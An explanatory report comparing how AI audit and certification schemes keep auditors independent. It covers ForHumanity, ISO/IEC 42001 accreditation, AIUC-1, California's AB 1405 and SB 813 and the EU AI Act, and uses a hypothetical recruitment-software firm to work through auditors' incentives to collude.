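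Small differences like these can add up, because Merrow has to meet every mandatory criterion. Suppose ten of these criteria depend on borderline evidence and each decision is independent. A strict auditor who accepts the evidence 90% of the time would have a 35% chance of passing Merrow on all ten. A slightly more lenient auditor who accepts it 95% of the time would have a 60% chance. Someone who checked one or two of the lenient auditor's decisions would probably find nothing wrong.

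A "should" criterion gives the auditor still more latitude. For example, one might recommend a new bias test after every software update. Merrow would rather test once a year, so it writes that its updates are minor and accepts the risk. It can pass if it documents its reason and a risk assessment, but the manual doesn't specify how good the reason has to be. One auditor might accept two sentences, while another might ask for test results from previous updates. A supermarket that saw only the certificate wouldn't know whether Merrow had followed the recommendation or given a reason not to.

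When criteria are vague, a paid auditor has an incentive to resolve doubt in the client's favour, and Moore and colleagues' experiment suggests that auditors tend to do so. Carrier and colleagues instead expect vague criteria to hurt the audited firm, because an uncertain auditor will decide that it does not comply. The incentive to favour clients makes ForHumanity's effort to write precise criteria more valuable, but it also means that the remaining vague ones will tend to help the client.

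Limiting auditors' discretion stops them from doing Merrow a favour, but it also stops them from failing Merrow for violating only the spirit of the rules. Under the code, if a company uses a loophole to satisfy every criterion while still doing the harm that the audit was supposed to prevent, the auditor has to report that it complies until ForHumanity closes the loophole. The code gives the task of alerting the ethics committee, so that ForHumanity can close it, to the "auditee", presumably by mistake for the auditor.

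Auditors and audited firms can also ask ForHumanity's executives to amend or suspend a criterion. If the appeal succeeds, the change lasts a year, and ForHumanity may extend it. ForHumanity, as the scheme owner, therefore gains some of the discretion that the binary format takes from the auditor.

### Inspections and withdrawal

Auditors must periodically let ForHumanity inspect audit reports and working papers of its choice. Working papers are the notes, test results and copies of documents that show how the auditor reached its findings. It matters that ForHumanity chooses the files, because an auditor would pick its good ones. Auditors normally have to keep their reports for seven years, so ForHumanity could inspect old reports as well as recent ones.

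The manual doesn't specify how often ForHumanity inspects or how many audits it checks. In the example of Merrow's auditor, lying stopped being profitable when the chance of exposure reached 5%. To reach that chance, inspectors would have to check at least one audit in 20, even if they recognised every false pass they saw. They would have to check more if false passes rested on generous readings of weak evidence, because those would be harder to recognise.

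Because certificates normally last only 12 months, the auditor can catch problems that have developed since the last audit, but Merrow also gets a yearly chance to replace an auditor it finds too strict. The manual doesn't limit how many years the same auditor can return.

The auditor can withdraw Merrow's certificate early if a regulator takes action over the system or somebody wins a lawsuit about it. It can also do so if Merrow reports a data breach, loses its records, stops monitoring the software, misses its own performance thresholds or makes major changes to its governance. The same applies if the software drifts from its original purpose or Merrow turns out to have lied to the auditor.

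None of these makes withdrawal automatic. The auditor decides, and it has the same reason to keep Merrow happy as it had during the audit. Withdrawing the certificate might also draw attention to the auditor's own mistakes. A "Cause for Concern" from ForHumanity may oblige Merrow to get certified again, but the manual doesn't prevent Merrow from using the same auditor.

### Duties and penalties for individuals

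The code makes an audit firm's staff personally responsible. Certified auditors must put the public's interest ahead of their employer's and their client's, and be ready to lose a client that tries to influence a decision. They may not accept a fee that depends on a favourable opinion, lobby for legislation on a client's behalf or represent a client in a dispute. They may not audit a firm if a close relative is one of its directors or officers. They must report any financial interest in a client and any recent job there.

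The code doesn't forbid auditors from taking a job with a firm they have audited, although a separate Code of Professional Conduct may. If an audit team leader hoped to become Merrow's head of compliance, the only rule that would apply under the code is a general instruction to report conflicts of interest.

Much of the code depends on auditors recognising their own bias. It lists five threats to independence (self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation) and requires auditors to withdraw when they feel they can't be objective. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that many biased auditors would still feel objective, because people greatly underestimate how much their role has biased them. A ban on owning a client's shares would work even if the auditor felt objective.

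Certified auditors, including those who work as consultants, must report a client's coercion or misconduct to their own firm's compliance officer. They must also report wilful misconduct by another certified auditor to ForHumanity's ethics committee. In some countries the law may require them to inform the regulator when someone deliberately evades a mandatory criterion. However, the code's practical advice is that an auditor who sees a colleague break the code should point it out, help to correct it if possible, and otherwise give the colleague a few days to confess before reporting it. This is a sensible way to treat an honest mistake, but it would also give an auditor who had taken a bribe a few days to hide the evidence.

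The ethics committee has at least five members. Two or more must come from ForHumanity's board, and the executive director may not serve on it. The committee investigates in confidence, but ForHumanity publishes the sanctions. They range from a warning to public censure, suspension and permanent exclusion. The committee can suspend an individual's credential or a firm's licence. If ForHumanity permanently bars a firm, it also bars the firm's directors and officers from holding such posts at any other licensed firm, which makes it harder for them to start again under a new name.

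The list of sanctions doesn't include fines, but the code mentions damages under the licence agreement. It says the sanctions "do replace" those damages, which is almost certainly meant to be "do not replace". Without the agreement, outsiders can't tell how large the damages might be.

### What is the licence worth?

The sanctions deter an auditor only if it has something to lose. In November 2025, ForHumanity's *Licensee* page listed eight companies and individuals. Their registration numbers look like dates and times between September 2022 and January 2023. If so, nobody had joined the list for almost three years. The list may be incomplete, since Carrier said in his interview that "numerous groups" license the work. He added that some do so to become compliant themselves, which suggests that a company like Merrow might sometimes take a licence too, though none of the four types is obviously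 meant for it.

Six of the eight entries show a certified auditor's credential. One shows only the foundations certificate, and one, for a company called Dragonfly, shows none. Dragonfly says it doesn't plan to have certified people on staff in the short term and intends to use associates from ForHumanity's community. This might be acceptable if Dragonfly offers neither certificates nor other services based on the material, but otherwise it is hard to reconcile with the manual. ForHumanity says the page includes "derogations", or permissions to depart from the rules, which are in tension with identical terms for everyone. It also mentions penalty notices, but none appears there. It is unclear whether ForHumanity has ever revoked a licence, and the lack of recorded penalties could mean that every licensee followed the rules or that nobody checked.

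ForHumanity has sought official approval, which would make its licence more valuable. Carrier and colleagues reported in 2021 that ForHumanity had submitted a scheme to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) for the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law and the model for Britain's. In the interview, which seems to date from 2024, Carrier said that the European Data Protection Board was reviewing a GDPR scheme and that approval might come in the next six to 12 months. There is no clear sign that either body has approved one. In July 2026, the A to H section of the ICO's register listed three schemes, for IT equipment disposal, age checks and online services suitable for children, and none was ForHumanity's.

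An auditor that lost its licence today could probably keep auditing AI systems under other criteria. BABL AI is not on ForHumanity's list of licensees, but it says its auditors hold ForHumanity's credential and follow its code. ForHumanity could revoke that credential, but BABL AI would still have its own criteria and clients.

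## How do other AI certification schemes keep auditors independent?

An auditor without ForHumanity's licence can still certify Merrow against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Such a system is the set of policies, objectives and procedures by which an organisation develops, supplies or uses AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical engineering, the IEC, jointly publish the standard but don't issue certificates. Outside auditors called certification bodies do that, and a national accreditation body supervises them. The accreditation body therefore has much of the power over auditors that ForHumanity gets from its licence.

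Accreditation bodies apply two further standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets rules for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July, adds rules for those that certify against 42001. BSI, Britain's national standards body, presented the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also certifies companies, including KPMG Australia. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so an unaccredited firm can still sell certificates to customers who don't ask whether it is accredited.

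ISO 42006 costs 159 Swiss francs, which would deter most job applicants from reading what it requires of auditors. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, left ISO and IEEE standards out of a review of AI audits because of "inaccessibility or underdevelopment". However, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body for certifiers, quotes both sets of rules clause by clause.

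The supermarket would learn less about Merrow's software from a 42001 certificate than from a ForHumanity certificate for the product. The 42001 certificate covers how Merrow manages AI, and it must state that it doesn't authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ForHumanity allows its logo on packaging, but Merrow could not use a management-system mark there. ISO explains in the final draft of 42006 that a separate product certification scheme can reuse the 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests.

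### Two years between advice and audit

ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids a certification body from selling management-system consultancy to anyone, including companies it will never audit. The ban also covers the rest of its legal entity and any company it controls. Accredia (2019), Italy's accreditation body, applies the ban even to standards for which the certification body has no accreditation. The auditor therefore can't hope to sell Merrow management-system consultancy later. ForHumanity, by contrast, lets a licensee advise one client and audit another.

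ISO/IEC 42006 widens the ban for clients seeking a 42001 certificate. The certification body may not advise these clients on managing information security, data protection or risk, so Merrow's certification body can't also serve as its external data protection officer. Nor may it recommend specific solutions for Merrow's AI systems. It can teach generic material in a public course, say that a procedure could be improved without explaining how, and check whether Merrow is ready for an audit. But the readiness check must not include advice or be used to justify a shorter audit.

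A company certified against ISO 42001 must also conduct internal audits, which it may want to hire someone to do. Its certification body can't do them, even if it calls the work an inspection or an assessment. ERM CVS, for example, offers both certification and internal audits, but its *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* limits internal audits to companies with which ERM CVS has no certification relationship.

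The time limit applies mainly to people and related companies. If a consultancy that has a relationship with the certification body advised Merrow, the certification body should wait at least two years before certifying Merrow. An individual who advised Merrow should also stay off its audit for two years. In the earlier example, a licensed firm that finished advising Merrow at the end of January 2027 could audit it 13 months later under ForHumanity's rule. An accredited certification body couldn't have given the advice at all. If a sister company had given it, the certification body would normally have to wait until the end of January 2029.

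For individuals, however, ForHumanity is stricter, because its code sets no time limit on the restriction. Under the ISO rule, the person who wrote Merrow's risk procedure could audit it after two years, even if Merrow had not changed it. The standard also describes the two-year wait as "a recognized mitigation", so a certification body could propose a different one.

Many auditors also work as consultants. *Question 33.1 Impartiality*, from European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, describes several certification bodies where most contracted auditors do so. ISO/IEC 42006 bans outsourcing in 42001 certification, but 17021-1 doesn't count an individually contracted auditor as outsourcing, even if another organisation employs that person. In a 2019 clarification that Accredia reproduces, ISO allowed certification bodies to use a consultancy's employees as auditors,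 provided that they dealt with the threats to impartiality and found no conflict of interest. The clarification relied on the same distinction between outsourcing and individual contracts, so it probably still applies despite the newer ban.

The shortage of qualified people makes such arrangements tempting. An auditor under 42006 needs four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and previous audits under supervision. Someone with this background could also earn good money as a consultant.

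### Commissions and other certificates

ForHumanity's code forbids auditors to pay for referrals, but accredited certification bodies may do so under some conditions. The International Accreditation Forum, the accreditors' worldwide association, agreed in 2010 that a certification body that had paid a consultant for referring a client could certify that client without waiting two years. According to Accredia, the client and the certification body's staff must know about the payment, management must assess the risk, and a committee on impartiality must review how well the controls work. The certification body must also examine the results of these audits more closely. The certification body polices itself on most of these conditions, although the accreditation body may decide to observe extra audits.

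Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body may not market its work together with a consultancy's, or suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant. If a consultant makes such a claim about the certification body, the certification body must correct it. Applicants must also tell the certification body who advised them. ForHumanity would need the same information to enforce its rule on excessive referrals.

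But there is no numerical limit here either. Accredia accepts that a sizeable part of a certification body's revenue may come from one consultancy's clients, as long as the risk analysis covers this and the impartiality committee approves. Accredia adds that it is "too easy to avoid controls". The committee's approval wouldn't make the certification body less dependent on the consultancy.

The consultancy ban also leaves other ways to raise V, the value of the client. Merrow might buy certificates for quality management and information security from the same certification body, and 42006 allows the certification body to combine the audits. If the extra certificates were worth as much to the certification body as consulting would have been, its financial motive would be just as strong, even though it would not be reviewing its own work. ForHumanity's ban on selling an audit client any other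 service seems to deal with this better.

Merrow still chooses the certification body and pays it. Accredia doesn't interfere with discounts, and it accepts a certification body with only one client, or one dominant client, if the body manages the risk, though Accredia would supervise it more closely. Accredia also says it is "almost impossible" to find out from certification bodies' accounts what they earn from some other services, and that an auditor who owned shares in a client could easily hide them by transferring them to somebody else.

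### The auditor's colleague decides

Under 17021-1, the people who audit Merrow may not decide whether to grant, refuse, renew, suspend or withdraw its certificate. Colleagues must make that decision after reviewing the audit report and the team's recommendation. If the leader of the audit team hopes to become Merrow's head of compliance, a colleague without that ambition may question a generous finding.

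The separation does much less to reduce the influence of fees, because the colleague works for the same certification body, which would lose the same client. The colleague also relies on the audit team's file. If the team saw a failed bias test and left it out, the report would look the same as one on a company that had passed.

A certificate normally runs for three years, with a full audit at the start, smaller surveillance audits in the first and second years, and another full audit before it expires. As an exception, the certification body may keep the certificate in force after a surveillance audit on the lead auditor's favourable conclusion alone, without a separate decision. A lead auditor who finds a major failure has to report it so that somebody else can review the case, but a falsely favourable report may not be reviewed. The certification body must monitor its auditors' reports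 in general, which is a weaker check than having a colleague decide each case.

Rotating audit teams helps a little. Accredia recommends that the same team do no more than three successive audits of a company. If the initial audit counts as one, a team could do it and both surveillance audits, then hand over before the renewal. A certification body that can't change the team should add other controls, such as observers. But Merrow can keep the same certification body, so the new team would have the same employer, with the same interest in the fee.

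Other rules make it harder for an auditor to do Merrow a favour by examining too little. ISO/IEC 42006 prescribes how to calculate the length of an audit, and the team may divide that time among its members but not cut the total. Merrow must say beforehand if it wants to withhold source code, raw data or other sensitive records. If the certification body decides that it can't audit properly without them, the audit can't go ahead until Merrow grants access. But a friendly certification body could decide that it didn't need the code.

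The auditor must also carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue. This partly solves the problem that a small auditor can't pay for a large harm. It may also weaken deterrence, because an insurer would pay some of the auditor's loss, which lowers L in the earlier inequality. Insurers usually refuse to cover deliberate fraud, so deterrence probably weakens most for careless or biased auditors.

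### Watching an audit

Accreditation bodies examine a certification body's files at its office and send assessors to watch some of its audits. Clients have to let these assessors attend. Watching an audit can reveal problems that the files don't show, such as an auditor who accepts the first answer to every question or doesn't understand how the software works.

Witnessing is a poor way to catch collusion, however. The certification body and the client must agree to the observers' presence before the audit, so everyone involved knows which audits will be watched. Suppose a certification body does 100 audits a year and an assessor watches two. The other 98 audit teams know that nobody is watching, so witnessing has almost no chance of exposing a false pass among them. If the accreditation body instead picked two finished files at random, each team would face a 2% chance that somebody would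 read its work. Even that would be below the 5% at which lying stopped being profitable for Merrow's auditor. Accreditation bodies can do both, and might use strange patterns in the files to decide whom to watch.

NABCB's checklist doesn't specify how many audits its assessors witness. It shows that certification bodies need only confirm a certificate's status when someone asks. They don't have to publish a list of certified companies, so a researcher might struggle to find out whether a certification body had ever refused or withdrawn a certificate.

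### A scheme owner that prepares the client

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 as a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy). *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the security company Mindgard, says that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditor and also has an insurance business.

One audit firm, Schellman, works under both AIUC-1 and ISO 42001. Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog* reports that the firm spent eight months becoming the first body accredited by ANSI, the US standards institute, to audit and certify companies against ISO 42001. Under that standard, Schellman grants the certificate itself. In February 2026, it also became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 (Schellman, 2026). Fieldguide, which sells AI software for audit and advisory work, said that May that its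 AIUC-1 certification came from AIUC and that Schellman had conducted it (Fieldguide, 2026).

In the unusual sequence Schellman describes, AIUC first helps the client fix gaps in its policies, practices and technology. AIUC then tests the agent, for instance to see whether an attacker can make it leak data or misuse a tool. Schellman then examines the evidence and determines whether the client conforms. Schellman says it acts as an independent assessor and gives no advice. According to a seller's listing on AWS, AIUC-1's impartiality rules bar auditors from helping clients prepare.

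The scheme owner comes close to reviewing its own work, though the auditor does not. If AIUC had helped Merrow design safeguards for an agent and the agent then failed AIUC's tests, AIUC would have to report that its own help had not been good enough. Schellman might notice a problem, but it needs AIUC's permission to audit under the scheme.

AIUC's tests still have an advantage over an audit of documents alone. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, says that the tests run thousands of adversarial prompts against agents, while the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. An auditor that wanted to do the client a favour could interpret a document generously, but it couldn't easily change the results of tests that someone else had run. AIUC also repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. These repeat tests check the agent, though,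 and might not reveal that an auditor had accepted a worthless policy.

AIUC's financial interest in insurance might make it stricter. GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani, presents the link with insurance through Lloyd's of London as changing incentives across the audit market. The idea is sound if the company that benefits from a certificate also pays when the certified agent causes harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that passing an unsafe agent earned AIUC $50,000 in fees and insurance income but added $200,000 to expected claims. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would lose $150,000 by passing the agent. If it paid only a tenth and other insurers paid the rest, it would gain $30,000, at least until those insurers noticed.

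Even an insurer that paid every claim would care only about harm that led to claims. A company might well claim for a data leak, but rejected job applicants would rarely know enough to sue over bias.

Auditor independence also depends on how much choice clients have. According to the listing on AWS, AIUC-1 had one accredited auditor in February 2026, so clients could not shop around for a lenient one. They may be able to as Sensiba and others join. Sensiba also says that clients work with the auditor throughout the process to gather evidence and identify gaps. Identifying gaps is part of auditing, but an auditor who helps a client collect evidence may find it harder to reject that evidence.

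### Who should have the last word?

In the ISO structure, the auditor's organisation decides whether to issue the certificate, and an accreditation body supervises that organisation. In the alternative, the scheme owner reviews the auditor's file and makes the decision. HITRUST, a US organisation best known for certifying information security in health care, has extended this structure to AI. An outside assessor tests the company's controls, and HITRUST checks the results before issuing a certificate. The IEEE, an association of engineers, authorises the assessors for its own scheme, CertifAIEd, which covers ethical questions such as bias and transparency. AIUC-1 resembles the second structure in that the owner's name is on the certificate, but it is unclear whether AIUC can overrule the auditor's finding.

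The main advantage of the second structure is that somebody outside the audit firm can read every file. Suppose a careful reader recognises 30% of false passes. An accreditation body that read one file in 20 would catch only 1.5% of them, while an owner that read every file would catch 30%. A 30% chance of being caught would be more than enough to make lying unprofitable for Merrow's auditor, which stood to lose $2 million if exposed.

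However, the owner may punish a false pass less severely, perhaps treating it as a mistake and sending the file back. If that cost the auditor only $200,000 in extra work and lost goodwill, the expected loss from lying would be $60,000, still less than the $100,000 that honesty costs on average. But the review also lets an honest auditor tell Merrow that the owner would never have accepted the evidence. If this reduced the chance of losing Merrow from 50% to 20%, honesty would cost $40,000 on average, which is less than lying.

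Neither structure does much about auditors inventing or omitting evidence, because the accreditation body and the scheme owner both rely heavily on what the auditor wrote down. The owner's own tests help, as AIUC's do, but only for properties it can test from outside. Reviewing each file separately may also fail to reveal a consultant and an auditor who reward each other with referrals. If the files named the consultant, an owner with every file could at least count referrals across the scheme, whereas an accreditation body sees only the certification bodies it supervises, and some of their competitors may be accredited in another country.

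The two structures also fail differently. If one certification body becomes lenient, the others can remain strict, though clients may then move to the lenient one. If the scheme owner makes every decision and becomes lenient, no client can get a stricter certificate under that scheme. ISO has little to gain from a false pass, because it earns the same 159 francs from a copy of 42006 whether Merrow passes or fails. An owner that sells certificates, preparation or insurance has more at stake in the result.

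The table compares ForHumanity's rules with those for accredited 42001 certification and with what AIUC-1's auditors and sellers say about that scheme.

| Rule | ForHumanity | Accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting ban | No audit and preparation for the same client within 12 months; no other services to audit clients | No management-system consultancy for anyone; normally a two-year wait after advice from related companies or by individual auditors | Auditors may not help clients prepare, but AIUC does |
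| Referral rule | No referral fees; no regular, excessive exchange of clients | No joint marketing with consultants; Accredia allows commissions on conditions | Unclear |
| Rotation | None in the manual | Accredia recommends at most three successive audits by the same team, or extra controls | Unclear |
| Recheck of files | ForHumanity may inspect files of its choice; frequency unspecified | A colleague reviews the file, though not always after surveillance audits; the accreditation body checks some files and watches some audits | AIUC retests agents every quarter; unclear whether it rechecks the auditor's file |
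| Public register | A list of licensees | Certificate status on request; a public list is optional | Unclear |

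## What do governments require of AI auditors?

ForHumanity, AIUC and the accreditation bodies can exclude an auditor from their own schemes, but they can't stop it from selling audits under other schemes. From 2029, California will be able to stop auditors from selling some audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which a law firm's overview on Mondaq describes as the first regulatory framework for AI auditors in the United States. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state and sets rules on their independence. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks.

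Neither law requires anyone to have an audit. SB 813 states this expressly in its enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed an earlier version of the bill in July. Its analysis, also titled *SB 813* (2026), notes that several bills had proposed mandatory audits in California but none had become law.

### Which auditors have to register?

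From 1 January 2029, nobody in California may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. For example, California requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer hired an outside firm to check that it was following its framework, that audit would be covered.

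A ForHumanity audit of Merrow under the EU AI Act probably wouldn't require the auditor to register in California, because it would test compliance with European law. The boundary is less clear when the same control serves two purposes. For example, an auditor might examine Merrow's bias tests for an ISO 42001 certificate when California law also required those tests. If registration depends on the purpose of the audit, the auditor could avoid it by describing the work as an ISO audit, but if it depends on the control being examined, many ISO auditors will have to register. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the registry, can adopt regulations that could settle this.

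Registration is much easier to get than accreditation. The auditor supplies its name and contact details, the state laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It also supplies its standard operating procedure, including the standards it uses and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes all this, though the auditor may black out trade secrets in the procedure. The law doesn't require the agency to examine the auditor's staff or watch the auditor work. The auditor itself must make sure its team is competent.

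Auditors must display their registration number in their advertising, and some customers will take it for a mark of quality. The registry has to carry a prominent statement that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it.

### California's independence rules

AB 1405 forbids an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. The wording covers relationships with anyone, not just the audited firm, so it might apply to an auditor that gets most of its clients through one consultant. But the law has no specific rule on referrals, and an auditor could argue that the consultant kept referring clients only because the audits were good.

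The ban on self-review is more definite and has no time limit. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, including any system, process, control or assessment that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the audited firm. A firm that wrote Merrow's bias assessment procedure five years ago still couldn't audit that procedure, though ForHumanity's 12-month rule would allow it to.

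An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if, in the previous 12 months, that person worked for the audited firm and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. A year after leaving, Merrow's former head of testing could help to audit the tests she had set up. The ban on self-review might not prevent this, because she did that work for Merrow rather than for the auditor. The auditor would have to decide whether her past was likely to impair its independence.

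The rule on auditors who move to the audited firm is weaker. An individual may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the firm while taking part in its audit. Earlier versions of the bill would have also banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped this. An audit team leader who hoped to become Merrow's head of compliance could therefore apply the day after signing the report. The ban on arranging a job during the audit can be enforced only if someone can prove a breach, and it doesn't prevent an auditor from working on the audit while hoping for a job later.

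Another provision is in tension with the ban on self-review. The audit report must describe, "if appropriate", measures that would reasonably fix each deficiency. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids such recommendations. If Merrow adopted its auditor's suggestion, the same auditor might have to judge the result a year later. The auditor would probably argue that it had only suggested the measure and that Merrow had designed and implemented it, but it would still have some reason to find that its suggestion had worked.

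The report must also state what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. This makes it riskier to skip something as a favour to the client, because the auditor must either admit the omission or sign a false report. However, the report goes to the audited firm, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for ten years.

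AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence and reporting requirements if they comply with the state's accountancy law and the standards of their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The large accounting firms are likely to want this work, so the profession's code may govern a good part of the market. Accountants have long experience of independence rules, which is a reason to trust them with this, but two auditors of the same AI company could have different duties because one of them holds an accounting licence.

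### What makes an IVO different?

An auditor that wants to become an IVO must send the state its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The agency must consider whether the auditor has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from these companies at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

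SB 813 sets no cooling-off period after consulting work and no limit on how long an IVO can keep a client. The agency could add both when it writes the criteria. A designated IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. These reports could reveal that an IVO had become dependent on one AI company, if the IVO recognised the change as relevant.

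The two tiers don't overlap completely. An IVO that conducts a covered audit has to register and follow AB 1405 like any other auditor, but SB 813 doesn't require IVOs to audit compliance with state law. An IVO that only tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might not be conducting a covered audit, in which case only the IVO criteria would govern its independence.

### What an audit does for liability

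Under SB 813, if somebody sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified in the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The company could offer the audit as evidence of care, and the court would weigh it with the other evidence.

An audit could also hurt the developer. Suppose an auditor reported that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, and the developer never installed the filter the auditor recommended. An injured user could use the report to show that the developer knew of the danger and how to reduce it. Since audits are voluntary, a cautious lawyer might advise the developer not to commission one unless it was ready to fix whatever the auditor found.

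It is also uncertain which audits count. The version of the bill that the Assembly committee analysed in July would have set up a commission to publish two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and one for more advanced safety, but the legislature removed the commission. Under the final law, the agency identifies existing standards mainly to write criteria for IVOs, so the parties to a lawsuit may argue about whether a given audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter". The provision doesn't require an IVO to carry out the audit.

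An early draft would have given developers much more. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified AI models. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

This would have made collusion more tempting. For a developer facing $20 million in claims with a 30% chance of losing, a certification that cut that chance to 10% would be worth $4 million. That is twice what Merrow's auditor stood to lose from exposure in the earlier example, so the developer could cover its auditor's entire loss and still gain. The enacted wording gives audits less legal value, which makes a false audit worth less but also gives honest developers less reason to pay for one.

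### How an auditor can lose its status

The agency can investigate a registered auditor after receiving a report of a violation. For any violation of AB 1405, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. The law itself sets no fines. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give it written notice and a reasonable chance to "cure or contest" the problem. An auditor can easily cure an out-of-date registry entry, but it is unclear how it would cure a false report that a company's customers had already relied on.

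From 2029, removal would bar an auditor from all covered audits in California, a heavier penalty than losing ForHumanity's licence. The threat is weaker against an auditor that earns most of its income elsewhere, and the agency can't use removal in the same way against accountants. If it decides that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

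The agency must write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must take account of conflicts of interest, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations (including in audit reports), and conduct that calls the IVO's integrity or competence into question. The last ground could cover a pattern of generous findings even if no single finding was provably false. But as long as no law requires companies to use an IVO, an auditor that loses the designation loses only a credential. It could presumably continue as an ordinary registered auditor unless the agency also removed it from the registry.

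### Earlier dates and a tougher proposal

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency these dates:

| Step | Date in the statute | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
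| Ban on unregistered audits begins | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

Registration will be voluntary for 13 months. Careful auditors may register early to impress customers, but an auditor with something to hide can wait until registration is required.

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, including independent verification of the safety documents that frontier developers file and placing IVOs inside their laboratories. The agency, advised by four outside experts, published its report in November. Under its recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu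 news agency, adds that IVOs would need a licence and have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

These changes would make the IVO designation far more valuable to auditors and the threat of losing it more serious. Regulators with unredacted findings could also compare different IVOs' reports. But the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December 2026.

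### Illinois and Washington

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, to be audited every year from 2028. In California, audits are voluntary, so a developer that expects to fail can decline one.

A company may have less reason to choose a strict auditor when the law requires an audit. If it needs the report only to comply, it may prefer the auditor that asks the fewest questions. The Illinois law covers only a few developers, so their auditors may depend heavily on a single client. Compulsory audits therefore need stronger independence rules than voluntary ones.

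The federal government had no binding equivalent. The Great American AI Act appeared in June 2026 as a discussion draft, so it gave no federal body power over auditors. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. If a company appointed an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, it might face embarrassment, but the accord would give nobody a legal right to object.

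### Europe's notified bodies

Under the EU AI Act, the outside auditor of a high-risk AI system is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has assessed and reported to the European Commission as fit to check products against EU law. Article 31 requires it to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its senior managers and assessors may be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not engage in any activity, particularly consultancy, that could conflict with their independence in the work they are notified to do. This resembles the ISO ban on consulting, but under the Act a public authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw the body's status.

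The Act also makes it harder for developers to shop around. A developer may choose any notified body that covers its kind of system, but it must declare in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another. Notified bodies must tell each other when they refuse, suspend or withdraw an approval. Merrow could still informally ask several bodies how they would interpret a requirement before applying to one of them.

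Merrow wouldn't need a notified body. The Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can be high-risk, and recruitment falls under one of them. In seven of the eight, including Merrow's, the developer assesses its own system and declares that it complies. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes identifying people from their faces, a developer needs a notified body only if harmonised European standards don't exist or it doesn't fully apply them. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve a notified body.

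So the strict rules in Article 31 will protect very few job applicants. Merrow's customers might still ask for a private certificate, in which case ForHumanity's contract would provide protection that the Act does not.

High-risk systems in the eight areas were originally due to comply from August 2026. An amending law has also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

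### Annual audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on the relationship between an auditor and its client. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These audits cover the algorithms that recommend posts and videos, although the Act isn't an AI law.

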